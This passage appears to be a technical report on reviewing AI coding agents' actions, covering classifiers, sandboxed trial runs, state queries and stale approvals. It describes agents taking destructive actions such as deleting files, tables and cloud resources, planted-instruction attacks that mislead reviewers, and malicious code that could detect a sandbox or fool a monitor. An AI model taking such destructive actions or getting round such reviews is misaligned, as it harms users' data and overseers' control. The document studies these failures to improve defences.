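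In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it takes a user's request to "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes) as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. Hidden state doesn't explain those misses. But the 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so they leave out any harmful deletion that nobody noticed.

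### Auto-review sees only requests to leave the sandbox

By default, Codex can read files, change files in its workspace and run local commands, but it can't use the network or write elsewhere. An action that needs more access requires approval. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that a second Codex agent can decide whether to approve the action in place of the user. This reviewer receives the exact request and a condensed transcript with the user's messages, the first agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls and outputs. It can also run read-only checks, but OpenAI says it rarely does.

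If it saw the outputs, this reviewer could notice that `mkdir` had failed or that a job's name came from a query, but it could also read instructions planted in them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that testing by people and models found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands.

It is unclear how much safety auto mode gains by withholding the outputs. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 attacks with planted instructions ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no reviewer, so most of the gap comes from the agents. Auto-review did help GPT-5.6 Sol, since 19.03% of the attacks succeeded without it.

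Trębacz and colleagues illustrate Auto-review's workload with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and were not reviewed. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After those refusals, the agent found a safer way in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. Some of those users may have approved things they shouldn't have, so the reviewer's false-block rate may be below 0.9%. On synthetic tests, it caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of attacks that used planted instructions to run an attacker's code or leak data. When the team added destructive deletions and data tampering to the attacks, the share it caught fell to 90.2%, though the researchers considered most of the extra misses too minor to block. On the hard part of the MonitoringBench benchmark,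 it rejected at least one action in 96.1% of the runs. These figures and Anthropic's 17% come from different test sets, so they don't show which reviewer is better.

The sandbox limits some damage regardless of the hidden state. `terraform destroy` needs the network to delete anything in the cloud, so with the default settings Codex would have to request approval even if the agent had swapped in the wrong state file. But the sandbox doesn't protect files inside the workspace. `rm -rf build` deletes the colleague's deployment scripts without review because the agent is allowed to change `packages/deploy`.

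Changes can also build up in the workspace and do harm later. The agent can rewrite the `test` entry in `package.json`, and the user may then run `npm test` in an ordinary terminal outside the sandbox. It can also collect customer records in `report.csv` over many steps and then ask to upload the file, in which case the reviewer checks only the upload. The reviewer has the transcript, but a script can write a file without printing anything, and the transcript may be incomplete. *Add guardian approval MVP (#13692)*, a change to Codex's source code, limits the transcript's length and marks where it has cut entries.

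### Looking up the git status and the push destination

Auto mode's classifier has since been given some facts that don't depend on the agent's history. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, such as `git reset --hard` or `rm -rf`, Claude Code runs `git status` itself and reports to the classifier whether the project contains staged, modified or untracked files. This can distinguish a `git reset --hard` that would destroy work from one run when everything is already committed. By default, the classifier treats the command as destroying uncommitted changes and blocks it.

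The check might not save the deployment scripts. They are not in version control, so `git status` could report them as untracked, unless `git` is set to ignore them. Projects usually have `git` ignore compiler output, and a typical rule, `build/`, matches every folder of that name, including `packages/deploy/build`. An ordinary `git status` leaves out ignored files, and Anthropic mentions only staged, modified and untracked ones. A report of untracked files also wouldn't be enough by itself, because the command might not touch the folder they are in.

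The classifier now also checks where a `git push` will send code. The same command can update a team's private repository or publish confidential code, depending on the destination. Claude Code trusts only the destinations configured when the session started, so an agent can't make a new one trusted by adding it later.

It is harder for the classifier to determine whether a repository is public. According to Anthropic's documentation, the classifier assumes a repository is private unless its address and name suggest otherwise or the classifier has read evidence that it is public. Claude Code removes all command output from its requests to the classifier, so the classifier doesn't see the result if the agent runs a command that reports the repository as public. The user can supply this information in a message.

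Anthropic has published one result that bears on the value of such facts. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, "primarily" by giving it more context about its environment, including the git state and whether repositories were public. The share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

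The improvement can't be credited to state alone, because Anthropic also added rules about handling data, which can change what the classifier blocks even when it has the same information. Anthropic doesn't report how often the classifier blocked safe actions on this test, so it may simply have become stricter. The test also used deliberate attacks, so the result is little evidence about accidents such as a deletion in the wrong folder. A better test would keep the rules fixed and give the classifier dangerous cases and closely matched safe ones, with and without the git status.

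### How to design a state query

A state query should return only the few facts that could change the reviewer's verdict on a command. For `rm -rf build`, these are the folder's full path, its contents and whether another copy exists. For `DELETE FROM orders`, they are the database, the schema and whether a transaction is open. Sending all the available state could make the reviewer worse. Anthropic suspects that its classifier did better without messages and outputs partly because a shorter transcript is easier to read.

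The harness should collect the facts itself, since the agent may be mistaken or under an attacker's influence. Project files can also be misleading. A `git` setting can hide untracked files from `git status`, so Claude Code reports them regardless of that setting. Claude Code also ignores lists of trusted destinations in the project's own settings, because a downloaded repository could add itself to the list. Developers can supply more facts through a hook, which here means a program that Claude Code runs after an action. The classifier treats the hook's notes as coming from the application.

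A query run in the agent's shell can return a false answer. If the shell has a function called `pwd`, for example, that function runs in place of the real command. On Linux, the harness can avoid this by getting the shell's current directory from the operating system. File names and contents can also contain planted instructions, so it is safer to give the reviewer yes-or-no facts and counts than raw text.

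The reviewer should read actual values rather than variable names. Gradion AI's *Approvals and permissions* describes this for an agent that acts by writing Python code. The user first approves the code as a whole. As the code runs, the harness stops at each shell command or tool call and asks for approval again, with the values of Python variables filled in. It also requests approval separately for each command joined by `&&`. But it treats a whole Bash script as one command, and its list of actions that require a separate request doesn't include direct Python calls such as `os.remove(path)`.

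If the agent submits `rm -rf "$OUT"` and the conversation contains no assignment to `OUT`, Claude Code's classifier blocks the command until the agent writes out the path or the user names it. Claude Code treats `rm -rf "$OUT"/*`, the command from the restarted shell, as more dangerous and doesn't let the classifier approve it by default. Requiring an assignment in the conversation is weaker than looking up the value, because an `export` in Claude Code doesn't last until the next command. By then, `OUT` may have a different value that comes from the user's own settings.

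The request should also report anything the harness couldn't find out. Codex follows this approach in *prompt changes to guardian (#14263)*, which revthe instructions for its reviewer. Under the revised instructions, the reviewer must be more cautious when the transcript has gaps, gather quick read-only evidence when the risk depends on local state, and verify the scope of destructive commands. Auto mode instead assumes that a repository is private, which treats missing information as reassuring.

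For the web shop, a harness could add these facts to the request:

| Question | How the harness finds out | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|---|
| Which folder will the command delete? | It gets the shell's directory from the operating system | `/home/ana/shop/packages/deploy/build` |
| What is in it? | It lists the folder | Three scripts, last changed before the session began |
| Does version control have a copy? | It runs `git status`, including ignored files | No |
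| Can the compiler regenerate the files? | It checks the record of this session | Unknown |

### Reconstructing a changing state from the log

A reviewer without such a query has to work out the current state from the history. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tests how well language model agents do this. The agent must move unlocked log files into an archive without touching locked ones, and it learns at the start which files are locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job switches one file between locked and unlocked and announces the file's name but not its new state. The agent always has the full history, and a simple program can replay it to find the exact state.

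When Qwen3-8B, a small model, chose commands without reasoning first, 22.8% of its attempts to move or delete log files or the task's report involved a locked file. When it reasoned before each command, the rate was about 1.9%, rising to 4.6% in sessions twice as long.

Seeing its old notes sometimes led the model to make more errors. The researchers took 75 cases in which the model had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then added an event that locked it. Without reasoning, the model wrongly moved the file in 31 cases when it could see its old notes and in 10 when it couldn't. With reasoning, it made the error in 21 cases when it could see the notes. Numbering the announcements and explaining that each was a separate event cut the errors from 26 to 13 when the researchers ran both versions again. A harness could easily number the events in a reviewer's log also.

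In another test, reasoning reduced Qwen3-8B's violations of the rule more than an accurate table of every lock did. The model broke the rule in 49% of its attempts with neither, 32% with the table, and 6% with reasoning. Even with the table, it often moved files listed as locked.

These results suggest a weakness in auto mode's quick stage, which answers without reasoning. If an action is dangerous only because of a `cd` or a file edit many steps earlier, the quick stage may miss the connection, and the action never reaches the reasoning stage. This is an inference, because Mouseli and Moayedi tested small models as agents, not reviewers, and Anthropic's quick stage leans toward blocking. If the reviewer could query the state, it wouldn't need to replay the log, but it may still have to reason about the answer.

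### When a gate acts on the wrong state

The harness can enforce an accurate fact that the model might ignore. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* compares several ways of using state in a purchasing project. The user asks for steps out of order, cancels one and mentions finished steps again. The agent must carry out each valid step exactly once unless the user explicitly orders a repeat.

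Qwen3-235B, a larger model working without reasoning, completed 38% of the ten-step projects correctly when it had only the conversation. An accurate checklist raised this to 55%, and an instruction at each turn, such as one saying that a step was already done, raised it to 84%. With a gate that refused any action conflicting with the recorded state, the model completed 98%. In one failure with the checklist, the model wrote that the step was already marked as done and then did it again.

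The gate works reliably only if its record is accurate. When the researchers added random errors to the record, success fell from 98% to 72% with an average of about 0.8 errors per project, to 41% with 1.9, and to 6% with 6.5. If the record wrongly listed even one step as finished, the gate blocked the agent from doing it, and the project failed.

A gate must also match each request to the right item in its record. When another model reworded the user's requests, the system matched about 98% of them to the right step, down from 100%. Success with the gate fell from 100% to 78%, because a single wrong match can ruin a 44-turn project.

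Enforcement also worked in a test based on an airline's booking policy, where it raised Qwen3-235B's success rate from 39% to 54%. But in a test where the agent had to judge from free text whether a task was due, a gate that enforced its own judgments lowered a smaller model's score from 63% to 55%. The gate refused about 22 choices per run, 17 of which were correct.

These experiments also tested agents rather than reviewers, but a reviewer that blocks commands based on a state query faces similar risks. Suppose the harness looks up `shop/build` while the shell is in `packages/deploy`. The harness would accurately report that the folder it checked contains only compiler output, and the reviewer would allow `rm -rf build`, which would delete the scripts. The paper recommends that a gate show which step it took a request to mean. For a deletion, the harness could similarly show the full path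 next to the folder's contents, so the reviewer can see which folder it checked.

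## Running an action in a sandbox and reviewing its effects

Trial execution runs an action in an isolated copy of the environment so that a reviewer can judge its effects before the harness keeps them. The command acts on whichever folder the shell is in, whereas a harness that looks up state has to select the relevant facts and may check the wrong folder.

### Dry-run options

Some programs offer a simpler version called a dry run, in which the program lists what it would do without doing it. `git clean -n`, for example, lists the files that `git clean` would delete.

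Few commands have a dry run, because each program's developers have to write one. Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues point out in *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* that `find` has none. In PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell, the `-WhatIf` option previews a function's effects only if the function's author added support for it.

Ansible, a program for configuring many servers, runs each step through a module, and its dry run works only for modules that support it. Ansible's *Check Mode (“Dry Run”)* explains that the other modules do nothing and report nothing. According to TechTarget's *Try out an Ansible dry run in under 5 minutes*, these include the `shell` and `command` modules, which can run any command. The dry run therefore shows nothing for the steps that are hardest to judge by reading.

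A dry run can also be wrong, because it usually uses different code from the real run. Lamprou and colleagues compared five programs' dry runs with their real effects and found that the dry run of `rsync`, which copies files, left out effects involving its log file. Some dry runs also change files. GNU warns that `make -n` still runs any commands needed to update makefiles that the `Makefile` includes.

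Lamprou and colleagues built a general alternative called `try`, which works with most Linux commands. It runs the real command but redirects its file changes to a separate folder, then lists them so that the user can apply all, some or none. MIT CSAIL's Mbox offered a similar choice earlier. In one example, a language model has written a script to empty the folder that contains it:

`rm -fr "$(cd "${0%/*}" && echo $PWD)"/*`

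Running `sh scripts/delete.sh` empties `scripts`. Running `sh delete.sh` from inside that folder makes the `cd` fail, so the path is empty and `rm` receives `/*`, as in the restarted shell. With `try` in front of the command, the user sees `/home` and `/etc` in the list of deletions and can discard all the deletions. In the comparison with built-in dry runs, `try` took 0.26 seconds on average and the dry runs took 0.03. The developers designed `try` for accidents, not for malicious code that tries to get around it.

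### How Caper reviews a command

With `try`, someone still has to read the list. Caper, which Wu and colleagues introduced in October 2026 in *Shall We Approve?*, gives the job to a model. It handles each shell command in five steps:

1. The harness takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works. The container has no network access.
2. It runs the command there while `strace`, a Linux tool, records file operations, new processes and network requests. It withholds the command's output from the agent.
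3. It condenses the recording into an effects report, a short record of what the command changed, read or tried to contact.
4. A reviewer model reads the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report. It allows or blocks the command and gives a reason.
5. If the reviewer allows the command, the harness keeps the container as it now is and passes the output to the agent. If the reviewer blocks it, the harness starts a new container from the snapshot and passes on only the reason.

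An allowed command runs only once, so the agent keeps the same changes the reviewer judged. A state query can't guarantee this, because someone may change the folder between the query and the command.

The full recording of a command is too long to be useful. Its median size is 62.5 KB, mostly routine events such as loading libraries, while the median report is 0.9 KB. The report lists lasting file changes (with a diff for small text files), network attempts and printed output. For output and network attempts, it also lists files that the same process had read beforehand. It lists any reading of password files, even if nothing else happened, and shows how much was left out.

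In one test, the agent ran `python3 scripts/check-deps.py`, a script that came with the project and appeared to check its dependencies. The report showed that the script had read the passwords in `.env` and then tried to connect to outside addresses, so the reviewer blocked it.

For `rm -rf build` in the web shop, the report would list the deployment scripts in `packages/deploy/build` as deleted. The reviewer could compare that with the request for a clean compile without working out which directory the shell was in. Like the ledger, the report couldn't show who wrote the scripts.

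The sandbox adds about half a second to an allowed command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. The reviewer takes about three seconds with or without a report.

### A migration that dropped three tables

In another test, the user asked the agent to run a database migration with `make migrate`. The `Makefile` target performs the migration but also deletes three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed the command, which was exactly what the user had requested, and the tables were deleted.

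Under Caper, the agent read the `Makefile`, then submitted the same command. The report showed that the database file, `app.db`, had shrunk from 32 KB to 20 KB. The reviewer blocked the command because the shrinkage suggested data loss and there was no backup. The harness restored the snapshot. The agent then read the migration script, copied the database to a backup file and ran the script directly, which completed the migration with all tables intact.

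The reviewer was right, but its evidence was weak because the report didn't mention any tables. The file shrank because the target also ran `VACUUM`, which removes unused space. In SQLite, the most common single-file database format, dropping a table normally doesn't shrink the file without that step. The report would then have shown only that the migration had modified the database, as expected. A list of tables and row counts from before and after the migration would be much better evidence.

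### SABER and YoloFS-Ext

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two benchmarks. The first, *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), gives an agent a reasonable request in a small software project where a careless approach does harm. Each run starts in a new container, and SABER uses fixed rules together with a model to determine whether the agent did harm.

Wu and colleagues used the 682 SABER tasks, out of 716, that need only a shell. In 275 of them, files or tool outputs contain malicious instructions. In another 174, the agent can choose between a safe method and a dangerous shortcut. In the remaining 233, the project's own files show that carrying out the request directly would be dangerous.

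SABER has no safe twins, so it can't show how often a reviewer blocks harmless commands. Wu and colleagues therefore built YoloFS-Ext from 13 small projects by Zhong and colleagues. In each of its 102 dangerous tasks, the user asks the agent to run a tool that does what it should but also deletes or overwrites a file the request doesn't mention. The tool may be a script, a `Makefile`, a chain of scripts or a compiled program without its source code. Each dangerous task has a safe twin that differs only in the tool's code.

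All the systems compared below used the same agent model, GLM-5.3-Flash. CARE applies fixed rules and asks a model about unclear commands, while the next three systems in the table are models that judge text. YoloFS shows the agent its file changes after each command and blocks nothing.

| System | Harm on SABER | Harm on YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
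| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The text-based reviewers blocked few safe twins only because they blocked few of these commands at all. Auto mode stopped the command in 3.9% of both the dangerous tasks and their harmless twins, and TS-Guard stopped it in 8.8% of both. The proof implies equal rates for a reviewer that can't tell the two apart. Caper stopped the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and the harmless one in 1.0% of the twins.

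Using TS-Guard resulted in more harm than using no review, even though it blocked 39% of all commands. It may have stopped the agent from inspecting the tools before running them.

The closest comparison is between auto mode and Caper inside Claude Code, because only the review method differs. Both used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewer model, so the auto mode figures don't measure its performance with Anthropic's own classifier model.

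Caper's advantage on SABER is smaller and depends on the kind of harm. Information leaked in 4.3% of the relevant tasks with Caper and 18.5% with auto mode. Data was destroyed in 14.3% with Caper and 13.0% with auto mode, and files were destroyed in 10.6% with Caper and 8.5% with CARE. With roughly 80 tasks in each category, these differences in destruction are too small to mean much. The evidence that Caper prevents destructive accidents therefore comes mainly from YoloFS-Ext, where the damage is always hidden inside a tool.

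Wu and colleagues also corrected SABER's rules for detecting harm after finding false alarms in their own runs. Under the original rules, Caper's rate was 9.0% and the other six systems ranged from 16.0% to 23.4%, so the correction doesn't explain Caper's lead.

The 1.0% false-block rate is harder to generalize. It counts only the command that runs the tool, and Caper blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 YoloFS-Ext tasks. Only 102 of those tasks are dangerous, so it must have blocked something in at least five safe twins. On SABER it blocked at least one command in 78.8% of the tasks, and nobody knows how many of those blocks were needless. The agent completed 48.6% of the SABER tasks safely with Caper and 57.4% without review, although with Caper it more often stopped or asked the user before doing harm.

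### Predicted and observed effects

A harness could ask a model to predict a command's effects instead of running the command in a sandbox. Wu and colleagues tested this on YoloFS-Ext by varying the input to the same reviewer model.

| What the reviewer received | Harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Conversation and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Conversation, command and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
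| Conversation, command and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Predictions reduced harm about as much as observations did. The harm rate was 3.9% with predictions and 7.8% with observations, but that is a difference of only four tasks, too few to show that predictions are better. However, the reviewer blocked 63 of the 102 safe twins when it was given predictions, compared with one when it was given observed effects.

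Part of the reason is that the predicting model could read the command and the files it referred to, but not compiled programs, so a dangerous program looked the same as its safe counterpart. The reviewer blocked every compiled program, including the safe ones, and harm from these programs fell to zero.

The reviewer blocked 46.2% of the safe scripts even though the predicting model could read their code, so missing information doesn't explain the blocking. Wu and colleagues attribute it to the uncertainty that a prediction leaves. If the model predicts that a script will probably only create three files, the script could still do something worse, so a cautious reviewer blocks it. Observing that the script created three files and changed nothing else removes the uncertainty about what happened in that run.

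The last row suggests that the conversation adds little once the reviewer can see the effects. This is partly because the hidden damage in the benchmark always affects a file unrelated to the request. In ordinary work, the user may have asked the agent to delete a file, and the reviewer needs to see the request to know that.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, found no such advantage for observation on a different benchmark, which tests whether agents respect limits on tools, resources and information. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent, a gate based on predictions raised the average safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. A gate based on sandbox runs raised it to 84.7, with a slightly lower task completion score (78.3 compared with 82.4). A violation of an access rule may already be visible in the request, which would leave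 less for a sandbox run to reveal.

Zhao and colleagues' results also show why a safety score should be read alongside a measure of useful work. When they reversed the model's predictions, so that the gate blocked actions predicted to be safe, the safety score rose to 90.1 but the completion score fell to 13.7.

Predictions can, in principle, cover later effects. *SafePred* (2026) argues that they help a reviewer recognize long-term risks when an agent operates a computer through its screen. However, Zhao and colleagues found that models often became worse at spotting risks more than one action ahead.

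### When only the agent sees the effects

YoloFS detects the same file changes as Caper, but shows them to the agent, which must decide whether to undo them. In Wu and colleagues' test, the agent undid something in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm.

With YoloFS, undoing changes usually worked, but the agent often didn't try. It had chosen the command and could treat an unexpected change as part of the job. Caper's reviewer is a separate model that must make a decision before the agent can continue. In Claude Code, the agent safely completed 22.5% of dangerous tasks with YoloFS and 40.2% with Caper.

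The comparison is somewhat unfair to YoloFS, because Wu and colleagues judged the files before the user's final review, in which a careful user might have rejected some of the damage. A final review can come too late for effects outside the file system, such as a command sending a password to a stranger, which nobody can undo.

### What one trial run can miss

Each system ran each task only once. The 95% interval for Caper's harm rate is 5.0% to 9.1% on SABER and 4.0% to 14.7% on YoloFS-Ext, and its false-block rate on the twins could be from 0.2% to 5.3%. The true uncertainty for YoloFS-Ext is probably larger, because the 102 dangerous tasks are variations on a few projects. Even so, Caper's lead there is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

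A report describes one run of a command, and the same script may do something different later. Caper handles part of this problem by keeping the results of the run it observed. It also instructs its reviewer to look for delayed effects, such as a new script that will run at the next commit. But malicious code could detect the sandbox and do nothing harmful there, wait until after the review, or print text designed to mislead the reviewer. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper, so the results don't show how well it would resist one.

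Trial execution works poorly for actions on remote systems. With the network off, `terraform destroy` would fail, and the report would show attempts to reach Amazon's servers but not the database the command would have deleted. Terraform's own list of planned deletions would be more useful. If a reviewer approved the attempt, the harness would have to run the command again with network access, so the reviewer would have seen a different run from the one that deleted the database. Wu and colleagues suggest sending requests to a recording program that returns placeholder answers, but these may change how a command behaves.

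Harm can also build up over several commands. Caper links a network attempt to files that the same process read earlier, but a new command normally starts a new process. In the auditor example, a report on the upload could therefore show `report.csv` as the source without showing that an earlier command had filled it with individual invoices. The reviewer would have to find that in the conversation. SABER includes such cases, and Hu and colleagues found that harm built up over several steps in 5.7% to 37.6% of the runs they counted, depending on the agent model.

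The reviewer can also misread an accurate report. When Wu and colleagues gave a weaker reviewer model a report of observed effects, its false blocks fell from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm was 33.3% with the report and 25.5% without it. For the stronger model, removing the diffs from the report raised harm from 7.8% to 13.7%, all of it from overwritten files, because a changed file size doesn't show that a comment has replaced the code.

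### Changes that never reach a file

Both benchmarks mainly test state stored in files. The safe twins differ from their unsafe counterparts only in a tool's code, and SABER's warnings and malicious instructions are mostly in project files or command output. The results therefore provide little evidence about dangers that depend on a Python variable or an open database transaction.

To cover those, a trial run would have to start with a copy of the session's memory. A new Python process wouldn't contain the calibrated readings already in `df`, so it couldn't show what a second calibration would do. The report would also have to describe changes in memory. The second calibration changes `df` but no file, so a report like Caper's would list no lasting change. FlowBook compares a notebook's data before and after each cell, which suggests a similar report is possible for Python. If an action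 sent a statement to a database on another machine, Caper could report only an attempt to connect.

Undoing a blocked action raises the same problem. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that if a harness restores only the files, a running program may still have file contents in memory that are no longer on the disk. Caper avoids this mismatch by starting a new container, but that would also end any Python session or database connection inside the old one. The agent would get its files back but lose its variables and any uncommitted database changes, including those from actions the reviewer had allowed.

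## Approvals that outlast the state they were given for

Caper runs a command before its reviewer judges the resulting changes, and it keeps those same changes if the command is allowed. In most harnesses, the reviewer approves a command before it runs. If the state changes in between, an approval that was right when the reviewer gave it can be wrong when the command runs. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and the interval between the check and the use is the check-use gap.

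### A `DELETE` that grows from 12 rows to 4,000

In the web shop, the agent wants to remove some old test orders, which all have the status `draft`. It submits this statement:

`DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'draft'`

At 2:00 the harness looks up the rows that the agent's statement would delete and finds 12 test orders, all with the status `draft`. At 2:10 a colleague imports 3,988 orders from an older shop, and the import script gives each one the status `draft` until someone has checked it. The reviewer returns from a meeting, sees only the original 12 orders and approves the statement at 2:20. The harness then runs it and deletes 4,000 rows.

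The agent could have prevented the accident by listing the 12 order numbers in the statement as well as the status. The statement could then have deleted fewer than those 12 orders, but no others. This works only when the agent can list everything it means to affect.

### How often approvals go stale

Researchers have only recently begun to study the gap in language-model agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a July survey, lists just two papers on it. In the earlier one, *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, and judged that in 56 of them, an early tool call reads something that a later call assumes has not changed. The 56 are tasks where this could cause an error, whether or not it did.

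Lilienthal and Hong also merged each pair of calls into one, which cut the average interval between the two from 1.7 seconds to 0.07. Merging can't help when a person has to approve the second call, and the approval may take twenty minutes.

*Approved Too Late* (Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik, 2026) measured how many approvals expire in five simulated systems that adjust themselves, such as a network of devices that should lose no more than 10% of its data packets. Depending on the system, between 3.4% and 24.7% of the actions that were acceptable when the system proposed them were no longer acceptable eight simulation steps later.

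The team then gave each approval an expiry time:

validity in steps ≈ distance from the limit / recent change per step

If packet loss is 4%, the limit is 10%, and the loss has been changing by 2 percentage points per step, an approval lasts (10 − 4)/2 = 3 steps. Setting expiry times this way reduced the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%, though part of the improvement may come from rejecting more actions. The formula also requires a quantity that drifts toward a limit. The number of draft orders went from 12 to 4,000 in one import, so an expiry time for a database statement is closer to a guess.

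Stale approvals also occur in released products. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories for flaws that developers had fixed in three agent products. In 5, an approval remained in force after the facts it depended on had changed. In the other 12, nothing had changed, but the approval did not cover what the agent did.

### Standing approvals

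A standing approval, such as "don't ask again", can extend the gap between check and use to months. The user judges one command in one state, but the harness then allows every matching command in any later state, including states where that command is harmful.

Such approvals are common. Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had a rule allowing certain Bash commands without a prompt. The rules of 5% allowed any command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters, such as one allowing everything that starts with `python`. Anthropic considers the two practically equivalent because an interpreter can run any code. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Sixty-two percent of users had clicked "don't ask again" for a Bash command or used a mode that skips prompts.

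Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit inside OpenAI, where a "sizable minority" of Codex users allowed every command beginning with `python` to run outside the sandbox. They blame frustration with approval prompts for routine network calls and simple scripts.

These figures count permissions and don't measure how often accidents happen. But a rule allowing `python` covers `python cleanup.py` whatever `cleanup.py` contains, so a user who read the script once has also approved every later version, including those the agent writes. In auto mode, Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to allow arbitrary code and sends the commands they would have approved to its classifier. The rules apply again when the user leaves auto mode.

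Standing approvals can also spread to other sessions and agents. In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) found that Claude Code applied a saved rule without a new prompt in all 20 test runs meant to represent a later session. In 18 of 19 runs, a second agent used a permission given to the agent that started it. Wang counts both as failures under a policy that ties an approval to one session and one agent. But many users who click "don't ask again" presumably want the rule to last, at least for commands like `ls` that are harmless in almost any state.

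### Comparing the state again before execution

The remedy is to store each approval with the action, its arguments, a fingerprint of the relevant state and an expiry time. A fingerprint is a short value that changes when the state does, such as a version number or a hash (a code calculated from the data). Just before running the action, the harness calculates the fingerprint again. If the fingerprint has changed or the approval has expired, it asks the reviewer again.

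| Stored with the approval | At 2:00 | At 2:20 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | `DELETE` on `public.orders` in the live database | The same | Match |
| Arguments | `status = 'draft'` | The same | Match |
| Fingerprint | Hash of 12 rows | Hash of 4,000 rows | Mismatch |
| Expiry time | 2:30 | Not yet reached | Valid |

The new prompt should show what changed, in this case that the statement now matches 4,000 rows instead of 12.

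The harness should make the comparison, because agents often don't. In Santos-Grueiro's tests with five models, the agents knew the authorization rule but mostly went ahead when nothing alerted them to a withdrawn approval, even when they could have discovered the change by looking. *Right to History* (2026) describes a design that reruns all its permission checks on an approved action, since permissions may have changed while the action waited.

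Under European rules, the code that approves a remote payment is valid only for the amount and payee the customer saw. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) cite these rules in *Approve What, Exactly?* and argue that approval of an agent's action should likewise cover one exact call, expire, and work only once. In four of the eight agent runtimes where they could measure this, after a call was approved, other software or a stored history could still change what ran.

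Single-use approvals matter for actions like refunds, where a retry could pay the customer twice. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that ties each approval to the current state and to one execution. Without the single-use rule, a repeated approval caused a duplicate effect in all 20 trials. Without the link to a particular execution and starting state, the system accepted all 45 approvals that belonged to a different execution. The complete system rejected all 45. The researchers planted the faults, so the results show that each check works but not how often it would be needed.

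A fingerprint protects a verdict against later changes, but not against something the reviewer never saw. In another of Wang's tests, the user had approved exactly `git commit -m "wip"`, and the repository had a hook that added every changed file to each commit. In 9 of 20 runs, the commit included a notes file that was not mentioned in the approval.

Wang then checked the runs against a stored approval that covered the user, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope and expiry time. This check would have stopped only one of the nine runs, in which the agent had added `&& git status` to the command. Adding the hook to a fingerprint wouldn't have stopped the other eight, because the hook was there from the start, so the fingerprint would have matched. The reviewer needed to know about the hook before approving.

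### Terraform plans, web requests and transactions

Terraform already rejects stale approvals if the user works with saved plans. `terraform plan` can write its planned changes to a file for review, and `terraform apply` then carries them out. A user named apparentlymart explains the check in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, a thread on the forum of HashiCorp, the company behind Terraform. Each version of the state file has a serial, a number that rises each time, and a lineage, an identifier shared by all versions in a series. The plan stores both, and Terraform applies it only if they still exactly match those of the current state.

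If Grigorev had reviewed a saved plan for deleting the duplicates, this check would probably have rejected it after Claude swapped the state files, because the files came from different series. Terraform also compares the external components the configuration uses. Satish B (2026) posted an error message in *Getting error (Inconsistent dependency lock file)* stating that a saved plan works only with the configuration it came from.

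Web services can do the same with HTTP conditional requests. When a program reads a record, the server can attach an ETag, a label for the current version. The program sends the label back in an `If-Match` header when it requests a change. If someone else has changed the record in the meantime, the server rejects the request with the error "412 Precondition Failed". An agent that read a product's price an hour ago therefore can't overwrite a price that a colleague has just corrected.

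Databases have used a similar method since H. T. Kung and John Robinson described optimistic concurrency control in 1981. A transaction reads data and prepares its changes without locking anything. Before making the changes permanent, the database checks whether another transaction has altered the data the first one read. If so, the first transaction starts again. The method is called "optimistic" because it assumes that conflicts are rare. Restarting takes a program a few milliseconds, but when an agent's action has to be restarted, a reviewer may have to answer another approval prompt.

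### Choosing the relevant state

Deciding what the fingerprint should cover is hard, because the harness misses dangerous changes if it covers too little and almost every approval becomes invalid if it covers too much. Terraform's serial has both problems. When a colleague changes an unrelated server through Terraform, the serial rises and every saved plan for that state file becomes stale. When someone changes a server by hand on the cloud provider's website, the state file stays the same, so an outdated plan still passes the serial check.

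Terraform's developers faced a similar choice about which changes made outside Terraform to show in a plan. According to IBM, versions 0.15.4 to 1.1 listed every such change they detected, but later versions list only those related to the planned changes.

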